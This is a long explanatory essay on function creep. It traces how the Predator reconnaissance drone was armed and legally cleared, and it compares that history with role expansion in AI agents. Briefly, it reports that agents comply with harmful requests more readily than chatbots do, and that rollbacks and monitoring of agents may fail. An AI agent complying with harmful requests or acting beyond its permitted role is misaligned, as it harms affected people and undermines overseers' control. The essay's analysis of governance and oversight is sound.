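# How tools fielded for benign purposes acquire harmful roles: reconnaissance drones, AI agents and the rules meant to foresee the change

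## Function creep, reconnaissance drones and AI agents: the basic ideas

The Predator was a remotely piloted aircraft that the United States bought in the 1990s for surveillance. It carried cameras but no weapons. By October 2001 armed Predators were killing people, and the aircraft later became the main tool the United States used for targeted killing, in which a state deliberately kills a selected person who is not in its custody.

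Software changed roles in a similar way when Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, went from labelling drone video to helping select targets. Companies and governments now deploy AI agents for monitoring and analysis, and those agents' role could widen too. People disagree about whether such changes come from drift, design or a reaction to events, and the answer affects which safeguards could have caught them.

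### From watching to striking

The Predator's original job was intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary. Attacking the adversary is formally a separate job, but both are part of the kill chain, the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, tracking it, striking it and assessing the result. An unarmed drone with a camera and a good data link already serves four of these five steps. Analysts can use it to find a vehicle, work out who is in it, follow it for hours and look at the wreck afterwards, but the strike has to come from somewhere else. Arming the drone with a missile therefore adds one step to a process it was already part of, which may be why the change can look small to the people who make it and very large to outsiders.

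"Benign" is an awkward word for a reconnaissance drone's first use. Armies relied on reconnaissance long before anyone armed a Predator, and even an unarmed drone helps to kill when an artillery crew aims by its video. Defenders of drone strikes object to calling the later use "harmful", because they see a strike as less harmful than the likely alternatives, such as a ground raid or heavier bombing. "Change of role" is a neutral term for any tool taking on a new use, whether by drift, plan or sudden decision.

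### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, rather than stopping after one answer as a simple chatbot does. It can use tools such as databases, messages or other software. The model reads the task and produces an instruction, such as a database query. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction. This loop continues until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

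An agent's permissions are the data it may read and the actions it may take, and they can determine its role more than the model does. Suppose a company has an agent that reads network logs and reports suspicious logins. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. If an administrator also lets it suspend accounts, its role changes, though nobody has retrained the model. That change can take one line in a settings file, whereas arming an aircraft takes engineers, tests and money.

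*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common, in an ecosystem that generally lacks transparency and standardized safety practices. It adds that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying models do as chatbots. If so, a model's good safety record in one role is weak evidence that it will be safe in another, even if the model has not changed.

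### Koops's definition of function creep

When a tool outgrows its purpose, the change is usually called function creep. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year use the term as a criticism, but that nobody had yet written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

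A system's proper activity is what the system is for, as opposed to everything it can do. A hammer is for driving nails, even though it can also be used to kill a person. The word "proper" implies a norm, so anyone who alleges function creep must be able to say what purpose the system was originally accepted for. This is often difficult. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that dominant interests define what counts as the purpose.

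An "imperceptibly transformative" change is a change in kind that people mistake for more of the same. If everyone can see the transformation, people will call it an innovation or a policy and argue about it in the ordinary way. Koops writes that creep differs from innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as transformative and therefore as something to discuss.

That explains the phrase "therewith contestable". The complaint is about the missing debate as well as the new use. Someone who calls a change function creep is demanding that debate, without prejudging its outcome. Koops's remedy fits this reading. As Kornweitz reports it, the people responsible for a system should regularly assess how it functions. If creep occurs, they should either argue that the change is in line with the system's purpose or take measures to make it more acceptable.

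The armed Predator only partly fits this definition, which covers imperceptible changes to data-processing systems. A video feed is such a system, as is Project Maven, but a missile rail is not, and people who arm an aircraft know they are changing it. A looser sense of function creep suits physical tools better: the gradual, contestable extension of a system beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Calling the extension "gradual" is still a historical claim that needs evidence.

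### Telling drift from a plan, a shock or a known dual use

A tool can reach the same new use through four different histories. In gradual drift, people extend the tool's use in small steps and nobody chooses the end point. In a hidden plan, somebody intends the later use from the start and offers a modest first use to get the tool accepted. In a sudden decision after a shock, an attack or a scandal makes acceptable a use that was unacceptable a month before. In dual use known from the start, makers, buyers and regulators openly understand that the tool can serve both purposes, and go ahead with it.

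The safeguard needed depends on which of these happened. A review before purchase can deal with a dual use that everyone knows about. It will miss drift, which has not started yet, and it will miss a hidden plan unless the reviewers can see internal papers. After a shock, people usually notice the change, so protection depends on whether earlier limits hold under pressure.

The end state looks the same in all four, so the evidence has to come from dated records of who knew and decided what.

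| Reading | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | Several small extensions, each leaning on the one before; practice that runs ahead of formal approval | A single order that changed the use; early papers that name the final use |
| Hidden plan | Internal papers, budgets or design features from before fielding that make sense only for the later use, beside public statements that omit it | Engineers who had to improvise the new function; sponsors who resisted it |
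| Decision after a shock | Refusal or neglect of the proposal before the event, approval soon after | Work on the new use already well advanced before the event |
| Known dual use | Contracts, rules or public debate that name both uses at the time of purchase | Real surprise among the people who accepted the tool |

The Danish police DNA database is a good example of drift. It opened in 2000 for a limited set of serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) traces how its use spread to burglary. In autumn 2000, police on the island of Bornholm wanted to solve a run of burglaries. The law did not let them register burglars, but a loophole let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene, and a new laboratory technique could extract a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt. Early in 2001, one suspect's DNA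 matched four stored profiles, and the case grew to 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined, and in 2005 parliament changed the rules so that police could register burglars too.

Practice there was more than four years ahead of the law. Burglary never came up in the six years of political debate before the launch, which suggests that the dual use was not known in advance. It is weaker evidence that nobody planned it, since planners do not always disclose their plans. The Bornholm police still acted deliberately, and the drift was the sum of such choices. Bøge and Lauritsen's main point is that a technology spreads only when people take it up and laws, techniques and interests support them. In their second case, that support fell short. European governments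 meant to link their national DNA databases by August 2011, but five years later the network was still only partly working because of incompatible software and missing parliamentary majorities.

Sweden's surveillance law is a harder case. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2022) traces it through decades of legislative papers. An act of the early 1970s allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not. It usually applied to three people a year at most. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the measure to citizens and declined: "To make further exceptions is out of the question." A second inquiry reached a similar view a year later. After the attacks of September 2001 and those in Madrid and London, a 2007 act gave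 the Security Service wide powers of preventive surveillance.

Refusal before an event and approval after it is the pattern a shock produces. But the limit had stayed in place after another shock, the murder of a prime minister, so the event cannot be the whole explanation. The government also defended the 2007 act as nothing new, citing the 1970s act as its precedent. Naarttijärvi found that later reforms relied on earlier ones in the same way. Sweden seems to have had a shock followed by drift, with officials describing even the big step as a small one. What officials say about a change at the time is therefore poor evidence of whether it was shock or drift.

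Function creep can also be hard to distinguish from known dual use. Kornweitz argues that face recognition and other algorithmic systems "are built to be repurposed", so creep is how they normally work and looks like an exception only to people who believe design can control use. This argument has some merit, and it would turn much supposed drift into known dual use. But a buyer who knows that a system could serve other ends has not agreed to any particular one. Critics also speak of creep even when the new use was openly agreed. US prescription databases began as a tool for prescribers, and many now serve criminal investigations. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* presents this as function creep, although it notes that state laws explicitly authorized police access. On Koops's definition, this is a doubtful example unless the legislators failed to see how much they were changing.

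All four readings miss some changes because the declared purpose stays the same. Naarttijärvi calls one type safeguard rollback. When Sweden's signals-intelligence agency gained access to cross-border cables in 2008, the government kept the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. In 2013 it let them direct it, on condition that they received nothing about ongoing criminal investigations, and in 2019 it dropped that condition as impractical. A tool can also become more powerful while its official description barely changes. For years Swedish legislators reused almost the same assessment of how far call records intrude on privacy, while those records went from numbers dialled on a landline to the minute-by-minute location of a phone. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that the idea of function creep cannot explain such shifts,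 in which a system's orientation changes but its institutional purpose does not.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard explanation of why people don't simply foresee a new use and forbid it comes from David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. While a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, controlling it takes much more time and money. Genus and Stirling (2018) quote Collingridge's 1980 statement of this problem in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

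Croy (1996) sets this out as a formal dilemma in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Trying to control a technology by predicting its consequences fails because early predictions are unreliable, and reacting to the consequences as they appear fails because the technology has become hard to change. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or air pollution on today's scale. Now the harms are plain, but the car is hard to change because other technologies have come to depend on it. People come to depend on a technology too, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that it gathers groups with an interest in keeping it. Genus and Stirling add that competition between firms or states makes the problem worse, because rivals race to perfect the same technology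 instead of exploring others.

Collingridge thought prediction hopeless and focused on keeping decisions corrigible, meaning that people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and then undo them at little cost. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without roughly predicting how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had ruled out. The objection seems right. Croy is more hopeful about prediction, since ignorance is usually a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908.

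A change of role doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the tool is already entrenched while the effects of its new use are as uncertain as those of any young technology. The tool has crews, contracts and users who want to keep it, but nobody depends on the new use yet. The new use may therefore be easiest to restrict when the role changes, provided that somebody recognises the change at the time.

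AI agents make both halves of the dilemma worse. Lawmakers already struggle to keep up with technological change, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the "pacing problem". Mistakes are also harder to undo. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work for agents, and that a rollback may be impossible once an agent has taken an irreversible action. It adds that close oversight is expensive and reduces the autonomy that made the agent worth deploying, a concrete example of what Croy says must be given up for corrigibility.

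Collingridge treated early ignorance of a technology's effects as unavoidable, but for the operator of an AI agent it can be partly a choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that minimal monitoring lets a company plausibly claim ignorance, while rigorous monitoring removes that excuse and brings a duty to intervene. This gives the company a reason not to find out that its agent's role has changed.

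## How the Predator was armed, 1993 to 2001

In early 1993 President Bill Clinton complained that neither the armed forces nor the intelligence agencies could find the Serb guns shelling civilians in Sarajevo. Satellites could watch Bosnia for only a few minutes a day. James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, wanted an unmanned aircraft that could circle over one place for hours with a video camera, and asked the Pentagon's drone office for one. Strickland, who was an officer on Woolsey's staff, recalls in *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone* (2013) that the office wanted more than a year and at least $100 million. Woolsey went to the company General Atomics instead, and its Gnat 750 drone was flying over Bosnia after roughly six months' work.

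On 12 July 1993 John Deutch, an under secretary of defense, ordered a more capable drone of the same class for the military. The journalist Richard Whittle later obtained Deutch's memo, and the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014) gives the specification it contained. The aircraft had to fly 500 miles from its launch point, stay over a target area for at least 24 hours at 15,000 to 25,000 feet, carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors, and transmit pictures while its crew flew it by satellite. These requirements describe a surveillance aircraft with no weapon, but they also cover much of what an aircraft needs to hunt a moving target, which helps explain why arming it later cost so little.

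General Atomics lengthened the Gnat's body and wings, gave it a new engine and a satellite link, and flew the first Predator on 3 July 1994. By 1995 it was flying over Bosnia. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted it for his service, which was retiring its last reconnaissance jets. In April 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry put the Air Force in charge of operating the Predator but left development and procurement with the Navy. Congress ended that split the following year. In April 1998 the Pentagon ordered the programme moved to Big Safari, an Air Force office that had modified special-purpose aircraft, often in secret, since the 1950s.

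Big Safari was largely exempt from the usual sequence of requirements analyses, risk studies and formal reviews. Whittle (2011) explains in *Predator's Big Safari* that it aimed to get "the 80 percent solution" to users fast. Fogleman had wanted a reconnaissance aircraft. Even if nobody intended anything more, the transfer gave the Predator to people who could alter it within weeks and who faced fewer reviews at which an outsider might have asked what it was for.

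Congress had already considered arming the Predator. In 1996 the House of Representatives voted to authorise $10 million for a demonstration of precision-guided munitions using a laser designator and a Predator or one of two other drones. The Pentagon opposed the proposal, and House and Senate negotiators dropped it. *Options for Enhancing DoD's UAV Programs* (1998), a Congressional Budget Office study, predicted that drones would eventually fly strike missions but described this as "still years from realization".

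### The laser designator of 1999

During the NATO air war over Kosovo, from March to June 1999, the Predator's video was of little use to pilots because they could not see it. Serb missiles kept most allied aircraft above 15,000 feet, often over cloud. A Predator could fly under the cloud and find a tank, but controllers at the command centre in Italy then had to guide a pilot to it by radio. Pilots recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009) that controllers had used an orange-roofed building as a landmark in an area full of orange roofs.

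General John Jumper, then commander of US Air Forces in Europe, suggested adding a laser designator. This device holds a beam on the target, and a laser-guided bomb steers towards the reflected light, so the pilot who drops the bomb no longer has to recognise the target. On 14 April the Air Force's acquisition office told Big Safari to fit one within three weeks. Its engineers found a 162-pound turret in Navy stock, bought for helicopters, that held a laser and an infrared camera. They fitted it in place of the Predator's own camera turret, so the aircraft lost its daylight camera.

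A laser-equipped Predator marked targets over Nevada on 4 May, a day before the deadline. Its front landing gear then collapsed on the runway, and the impact damaged the turret. On 12 May another aircraft guided bombs dropped by F-15 fighters, and three out of four hit.

On 2 June, the operator of a Predator over Kosovo followed a Serb military vehicle to a barn or garage and pointed the drone's laser at the building. According to Whittle, an A-10 attack jet then dropped a 500-pound bomb on it. But the trade publication FlightGlobal reported in 2000 that technical problems with the manned aircraft had prevented the attack. It's hard to be sure what happened, because the operator died in 2005 and other people's memories conflicted even about the type of vehicle.

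Either way, the Predator had taken on a new role in strikes. Until then, another crew had to find the same vehicle for itself before it could attack. With the laser, the Predator's operator chose where the bomb would land, and the pilot overhead mainly had to release it. The aircraft was therefore equipped to take part in a strike more than two years before it fired a missile in war. The change was easy to miss because the Predator still carried no weapons.

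After the war, Air Combat Command, which ran the Predator fleet, removed the laser turrets and put the ordinary cameras back because the designator was not an official requirement. Jumper took over that command in February 2000, asked about the lasers and was furious to learn that they were in storage. This episode counts against seeing the arming of the Predator as drift, because the organisation had returned the aircraft to its accepted purpose and changed course again only when a general intervened.

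### Jumper's order and the choice of Hellfire

In a message on 1 May 2000, Air Combat Command told Air Force headquarters and the other commands concerned that the idea of the Predator as just a reconnaissance aircraft "no longer applies". The Predator would now find and mark targets for other aircraft, and the command was also moving on to "the next logical step", arming it. Whittle attributes the same phrase to Curt Weldon, the congressman behind the 1996 proposal, apparently based on a letter Weldon wrote in 2004, so it is unclear who used it first.

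Jumper wanted to arm the Predator because of the war in Kosovo. He wanted to hit "fleeting targets", which move or hide before an attack aircraft can reach them. If the aircraft that finds the target also carries the weapon, nobody has to call in a second crew and describe where the target is.

Major General Michael Kostelnik, who ran the Air Force's armament centre in Florida, saw a chance to promote a bomb his centre was developing. His staff proposed to drop a live one from a Predator by May 2001, for $3.43 million. The general responsible for the programme gave the work to Big Safari instead. On 21 June, Jumper heard three options.

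| Weapon | Weight | Availability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Smart Bomb, guided by GPS | 250 pounds | Production in six or seven years | Only one test article existed |
| Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile | 100 pounds | Production in 2007 at the earliest | Greater technical risk |
| Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile for helicopters | 98 pounds | More than 11,000 in Army stock | Nobody knew what its launch would do to the Predator |

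Fitting the Hellfire would cost as little as $485,000, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. Colonel Robert Dehnert, who gave the briefing, still proposed the Small Smart Bomb, partly to keep the Army out of the project, but Jumper chose the Hellfire.

The choice of the Hellfire owed a good deal to Kosovo. The missile homes on laser light, and Navy helicopters already fired it using the same turret that Big Safari had fitted to the Predator in 1999. The Predator had therefore flown with the equipment to aim a Hellfire a year before anyone ordered an armed version. An engineer comparing weapons in June 2000 would naturally favour a missile that worked with equipment the aircraft had already carried, whatever the reason it was fitted.

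According to Whittle, Dehnert returned in mid-July with two plans. One would take nine months and cost $1.3 million, with medium technical risk. The other would take three months and cost $1.5 million, but it carried high risk and would disrupt all other Predator work. Jumper ordered both and gave Big Safari $3 million, about $200,000 more than their combined cost. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports instead that the first offer was five years and $15 million, that Jumper responded by offering $3 million and three months, and that the aircraft qualified 61 days later. Whittle's version is safer to rely on, because he worked from the briefing papers of July 2000 and the first firing in flight came seven months after them.

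Bill Grimes, Big Safari's director, asked the Army's missile experts whether a Predator could fire a Hellfire "without knocking it out of the sky". Nobody was sure. On a helicopter, a spring holds the missile on its rail until the thrust reaches 600 pounds, and that much force might have torn off the Predator's wing. The engineers had to lower the threshold to about 235 pounds. Each wing had an attachment point that could hold 100 pounds, enough for the missile but not for the missile and its launcher, so General Atomics designed new ribs and brackets.

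The missile's exhaust, at up to 1,050 degrees Fahrenheit, was less of a problem than people had feared. Engineers calculated that the missile would be 16 feet past the Predator's nose within a quarter of a second, and that the tail would be exposed to no more than 440 degrees. The missile's software also needed changing, because helicopters fire the Hellfire from below 2,000 feet and the Predator normally flew at about 15,000. By mid-October 2000 the team could go no further until government lawyers settled an arms-control question, which they did in late December.

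### From a tank in the desert to a house

On 23 January 2001 the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a small mountain at China Lake, California, and fired an inert Hellfire at a tank three miles away. The missile hit the turret, and the Predator did not break apart. The team first launched a missile in flight on 16 February, over Nevada. A laser on the ground marked the tank, and the missile, again inert, hit about six inches right of the turret's centre. On 21 February the team fired a live missile from 2,000 feet using the Predator's own laser, so one aircraft could now carry out every step of the kill chain.

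These were easy conditions. As FlightGlobal reported, the tanks were stationary, the height was normal for a helicopter, and the crew used a direct radio link instead of the satellite connection they would need in a distant war. In late May the team fired from increasing heights, up to 15,000 feet.

The armed Predator had begun as a way to hit vehicles, but that spring the tests also covered killing one man inside a building. The CIA was looking for Osama bin Laden and wanted to know whether a Hellfire fired into his house in Afghanistan would kill him, so it gave Big Safari money and specifications for a simple adobe building. Crews put plywood figures inside and fired at it. The Hellfire's warhead directs its force forward to pierce armour, so the missile went through the wall and buried itself in the ground. Anyone inside who was not very close would probably have survived without serious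 injury. The engineers started asking the Army whether they could make the missile scatter fragments over a wider area.

Big Safari was also devising a way to fly the aircraft from the United States, so that no third country would have to host the crew. A satellite over southwest Asia, a ground antenna in Europe and a fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic linked the crew to the aircraft. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the Afghan war, a crew at CIA headquarters in Virginia fired a Hellfire from a Predator in combat for the first time. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men whom the Americans took for bodyguards of the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar.

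### Whether the arming was drift

The historian Christopher Fuller (2018), in *The Origins of the Drone Program*, starts the story before 1993, with the CIA's creation of a Counterterrorist Center under Duane Clarridge in 1986. Clarridge commissioned a secret drone, the Eagle Program, to look for American hostages in Beirut. It had an infrared camera and a quiet wooden propeller, and could also carry small rockets to fire at chosen targets. The rockets offered an option between shooting a target and a bombing raid like the one on Libya that killed 37 civilians in April 1986. The Iran-Contra scandal then removed the programme's backers, and the centre never used the drone.

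Fuller's doctoral thesis, *The eagle comes home to roost* (2014), concludes that American drone killing fulfilled a "long-held desire" to strike terrorists first. It describes "a gradual evolution" over three decades and treats the drone as merely the current tool. This explains why a counterterrorism centre would want such a weapon, which the engineering record can't explain. It also draws attention to the manufacturer, General Atomics. Before the Gnat, the company's owners had their engineers design an explosive drone to attack fuel stores in Nicaragua. Thomas Cassidy, who ran its aircraft business, told Whittle that people there had thought about arming the Predator from its earliest days. The attachment points in the Predator's wings were partly for carrying weapons.

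The desire for an armed drone links Eagle to the Predator more strongly than the aircraft's development does. Fuller traces the development through Abraham Karem, the engineer whose bankrupt drone business General Atomics bought. On Fuller's account, a Pentagon official who admired Eagle supported a similar drone that Karem's company was building for the Army. But Strickland says Karem's long-endurance drone, Amber, grew out of Pentagon research, and the Congressional Budget Office dates it from 1984, two years before Clarridge's centre existed. Karem passed on an aircraft that could stay up for more than 30 hours, not one armed with rockets.

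Fuller's evidence also shows that the desire had faded by 2000, when staff at the same CIA centre resisted a White House proposal to look for bin Laden with an unarmed Predator. Fuller explains their resistance by saying that the centre had become averse to risk since Clarridge's day. Fuller may well be right, but the aim had still lapsed at the CIA just as the Air Force was arming the aircraft for other reasons.

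Whittle's documentary evidence is strongest on Jumper's reasons for arming the Predator. Jumper's message went out nearly two months before the CIA's director agreed to even an unarmed search for bin Laden. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives Jumper another motive, frustration over Predator footage of bin Laden, but the Predator first filmed bin Laden in September 2000, four months after the order. However, the White House counterterrorism coordinator had proposed the Predator search on 25 April, six days before Jumper's message, and Whittle thinks the sudden demand to arm the aircraft within four months was "likely coming from the White House". The decision to arm the Predator seems to have come from experience in Kosovo, with the search for bin Laden in Afghanistan adding some of the urgency.

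An institute founded by the Air Force Association published Whittle's 2011 paper, which draws heavily on interviews with the people who did the work. Whittle calls the result "an Air Force success story". The paper is a very good account of how the Predator got a missile, but it covers much less about why a government with such an aircraft would use it to kill selected people.

In *The emergence of lethal surveillance*, Katharine Kindervater traces drones through the world wars, the Cold War and the 1990s and finds two trends. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance became more important, and armed forces developed dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets found during an operation rather than listed beforehand. Together these trends led to what she calls lethal surveillance, which links watching directly to targeted killing. On this view, the designator added in 1999 can be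 explained without a secret plan to arm the Predator. An air force trying to hit moving vehicles will keep reducing the time between seeing a target and bombing it, and arming the aircraft that carries the camera is an obvious way to do that.

But such a long convergence doesn't easily explain why the Predator was armed when it was. In December 1971 an Air Force squadron fired a guided missile from a Firebee target drone, and the Navy already had a drone helicopter that carried torpedoes. The Navy retired its helicopter the same year, and the Air Force lost interest in drones when American involvement in Vietnam ended. *Automating Violence*, a history of American drone warfare from 1900 to 1970, describes "a narrative of fits and starts". A trend that could stall for a quarter of a century needed somebody to restart it and, judging by the records, that was Jumper.

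Known dual use therefore describes the arming better than "drift" or a plan held from the start. Congress had considered and rejected an armed Predator in 1996. A named general later ordered the arming, writing that the old purpose had lapsed, and the trade press reported it. The best evidence for a plan held from the start is the wing attachment points, but they could carry any kind of payload and were too weak for a Hellfire with its launcher.

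The attacks of September 2001 expanded the effort to arm the Predator but did not start it, as the drone had been firing live missiles since February. Before the war, the Air Force had requested funding for only six replacement Predators. On 12 December 2001 Jumper, by then chief of staff, approved a requirement to fit Hellfires to all Predators.

The turn to killing selected people looks much more like drift. Jumper wanted a weapon for targets like the vehicles in Kosovo, and the CIA then saw a use for it against bin Laden. Big Safari was testing missiles on the adobe house months before the government had decided whether the CIA could lawfully fire one, a question still open on 4 September 2001. In July the Air Force told members of Congress that another $2.275 million would complete a "demonstration", but according to the National Security Archive, the real purpose was a possible mission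 to kill bin Laden. Practice came before approval, as it did with the Danish burglary profiles. A reviewer who asked Jumper in May 2000 what the missile was for could have received an honest answer about fleeting battlefield targets without learning that it would be tested on the house.

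## How treaty lawyers and Congress cleared the armed Predator

When Colonel Dehnert briefed General Jumper on weapons for the Predator on 21 June 2000, he also warned that Congress might have to approve the project as a "new start" and that a Pentagon committee would have to decide whether an armed Predator violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Whittle recounts that the people responsible for checking such changes held up the work twice in the second half of 2000, but had let it go ahead by Christmas.

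### What the treaty banned

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, conventional as well as nuclear. The Senate voted 69 to 28 against exempting conventionally armed cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text*. The Hellfire's conventional warhead therefore could not exempt the Predator from the treaty.

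The treaty's text, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The ban covers cruise missiles that launch from the ground, have a range within the treaty's limits and are "weapon-delivery vehicles". A Predator has wings, an engine and nobody aboard, and it takes off from a runway. The treaty measures a cruise missile's range by how far it can fly before its fuel runs out, and a Predator flying for 24 hours at its cruising speed of 80 knots covers about 3,500 kilometres, which is within the limits. An unarmed Predator was legal because it delivered no weapon, but adding a missile seemed to bring it under the ban.

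The treaty also banned flight tests of these missiles, so the Air Force had to settle the legal question before firing a trial shot. And once either country had tested a missile for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle. The Air Force owned 16 Predators and planned to have bought 48 by the end of 2003, according to Air & Space Magazine. If the Predator was a cruise missile, a single weapons test could have made the whole reconnaissance fleet illegal.

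### The State Department's opinion and the certification

The trade press was already discussing ways round the treaty that summer. On 24 July, *Murphy's Law* (Cole, 2000), a column on the military news site StrategyPage, reported that the ban did not cover vehicles launched from ships, so the Navy could have combat drones even if the other services could not. Nine days later, *Warplanes* (Cole, 2000) reported that the Pentagon now considered an armed Predator legal because it returns to base.

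That report was premature. In September the Air Force learned of an opinion from the State Department's general counsel that an armed Predator would be a ground-launched cruise missile, which the treaty banned. The National Security Archive has published the e-mails that followed. On 8 September Colonel James Clark, who had worked on the Predator for the Air Force's chiefs of staff, forwarded a warning that the opinion would be a "serious setback" for the aircraft and for planned combat drones. "Sir we need help!" Clark told the assistant vice chief of staff, adding that the Air Force's civilian and military heads would need to be involved to get the opinion reversed. Later that month Jumper wrote to the chief of staff, General Michael Ryan, that the opinion should not be allowed "to stand or to ripen". Ryan agreed and thanked Jumper for volunteering to be "Your Junk Yard Dog". As the archive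 summarises them, the e-mails are about the harm the opinion would do and who could get it reversed, and contain little about what the treaty means.

Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had been a deputy assistant secretary of state when the two governments negotiated the treaty. He argued that the Predator was not a cruise missile, because a cruise missile by definition had a warhead and the Predator had none. He said it was merely a platform, with landing gear, that came back after a mission.

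Clarke, who helped settle the treaty question, also wanted the armed Predator. He had proposed the White House search for bin Laden with an unarmed Predator, and in December 2000 he wrote a strategy paper for the incoming Bush administration that called for "preparation of an armed version". He may still have been right about the treaty, but he had a use for the aircraft that was quite different from Jumper's.

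While the lawyers deliberated, Big Safari could not attach a missile to a complete Predator. To test the electronics without assembling an armed aircraft, its engineers took the wings off, propped them on saw horses and ran wires from a missile on one wing to the computer in the fuselage. They then waited more than nine weeks for a decision. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later testified that while the treaty review was still open, Air Force and CIA officers had begun to discuss using the armed Predator against "high value targets".

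On 21 December Jacques Gansler, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, certified that the project complied with the INF Treaty and two other arms-control treaties. The Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000) also cleared the X-45A, an experimental drone designed from the start to carry weapons. It covered the Predator's "weapons test plans as briefed" to the Pentagon's Compliance Review Groups, one for each treaty. The Air Force had to report any change that might raise a treaty concern, such as basing combat drones in Europe, the example in the covering memo.

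The reasoning is in an attachment that the Pentagon still withholds. According to the National Security Archive, the decision came after Clarke intervened, but outsiders can't check whether the groups adopted Clarke's argument, improved on it or relied on something else. The certification's sign-off sheets list only Pentagon offices, and the released pages don't show whether the State Department's general counsel had changed position.

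### Whether an armed Predator was a cruise missile

Clarke's point about the warhead is weak. In May 1988 the two governments exchanged notes on the meaning of "weapon-delivery vehicle" and gave them the same force as the treaty. The notes, reproduced in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), cover any ground-launched missile in the banned range that either side has tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon". They define a weapon as any warhead, mechanism or device designed to damage or destroy a target, and do not require it to be built into the vehicle. The Hellfire that an armed Predator carries is plainly such a device.

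The argument that a Predator returns to base is much stronger. People don't ordinarily call something a missile if it lands and flies again the next day. The treaty's rule for measuring range is also written for a one-way trip, since it measures from the point of launch to the "point of impact" and assumes flight "until fuel exhaustion", whereas a Predator is meant to land before its fuel runs out. The United States later used this argument to defend its armed drones, saying in a State Department fact sheet quoted in Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) that "missile" in the treaty applies to "one-way systems", which excludes reusable drones.

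But the treaty has its own definition of a cruise missile, which doesn't require a one-way flight. Lawyers normally prefer a treaty's definition to a word's everyday meaning. The range rule is evidence of what the negotiators had in mind, but it only explains how to measure a missile's range and doesn't settle what counts as a missile.

American reconnaissance drones were in use long before 1987, and the Air Force had fired a missile from a drone in 1971. Cole (2001) was therefore wrong to write in *Warplanes* that such treaties came before "the concept of unmanned recon drones", and it is hard to argue that the negotiators never thought about armed drones. They could have exempted aircraft that return to base if they had wanted to, though perhaps they thought the exemption too obvious to need writing down.

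Russia's position does not fully support either reading. The Russian Foreign Ministry says it has objected since 2001 that the United States unilaterally took heavy combat drones out of the treaty. *US refused to add corrections on UCAVs to INF Treaty*, a 2019 report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying Russia understood "perfectly well" that a drone comes back and a cruise missile does not. He said Russia had proposed a protocol stating this difference, and the Americans refused. Russia therefore accepted Clarke's distinction but thought the treaty needed amending before anyone could rely on it.

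Russia also had tactical reasons to complain, since Washington was accusing it of fielding a banned missile of its own. According to the American Society of International Law, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said the American breach began in 1999, although no Predator fired a missile until 2001. Washington noted in its fact sheet that Russian firms were also developing armed drones.

The State Department's general counsel had the better case on the wording alone. The Pentagon's reading better fits a treaty about missiles, and both governments may well have agreed to it if asked in 1987. A protocol would have settled the matter publicly, but negotiating one would have taken time, and the Air Force wanted to fire a missile within months.

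### What Congress approved

In response to the INF Treaty, Congress had given the Navy-run office that managed drone programmes authority over "nonlethal" drones only. Because this restriction applied to the office, it was apparently no longer an obstacle to arming the Predator once Congress had taken the aircraft away from the Navy and the Pentagon had given it to Big Safari. The House intelligence committee had urged the Air Force to consider Big Safari, praising its "rapid, flexible, and innovative acquisition approaches".

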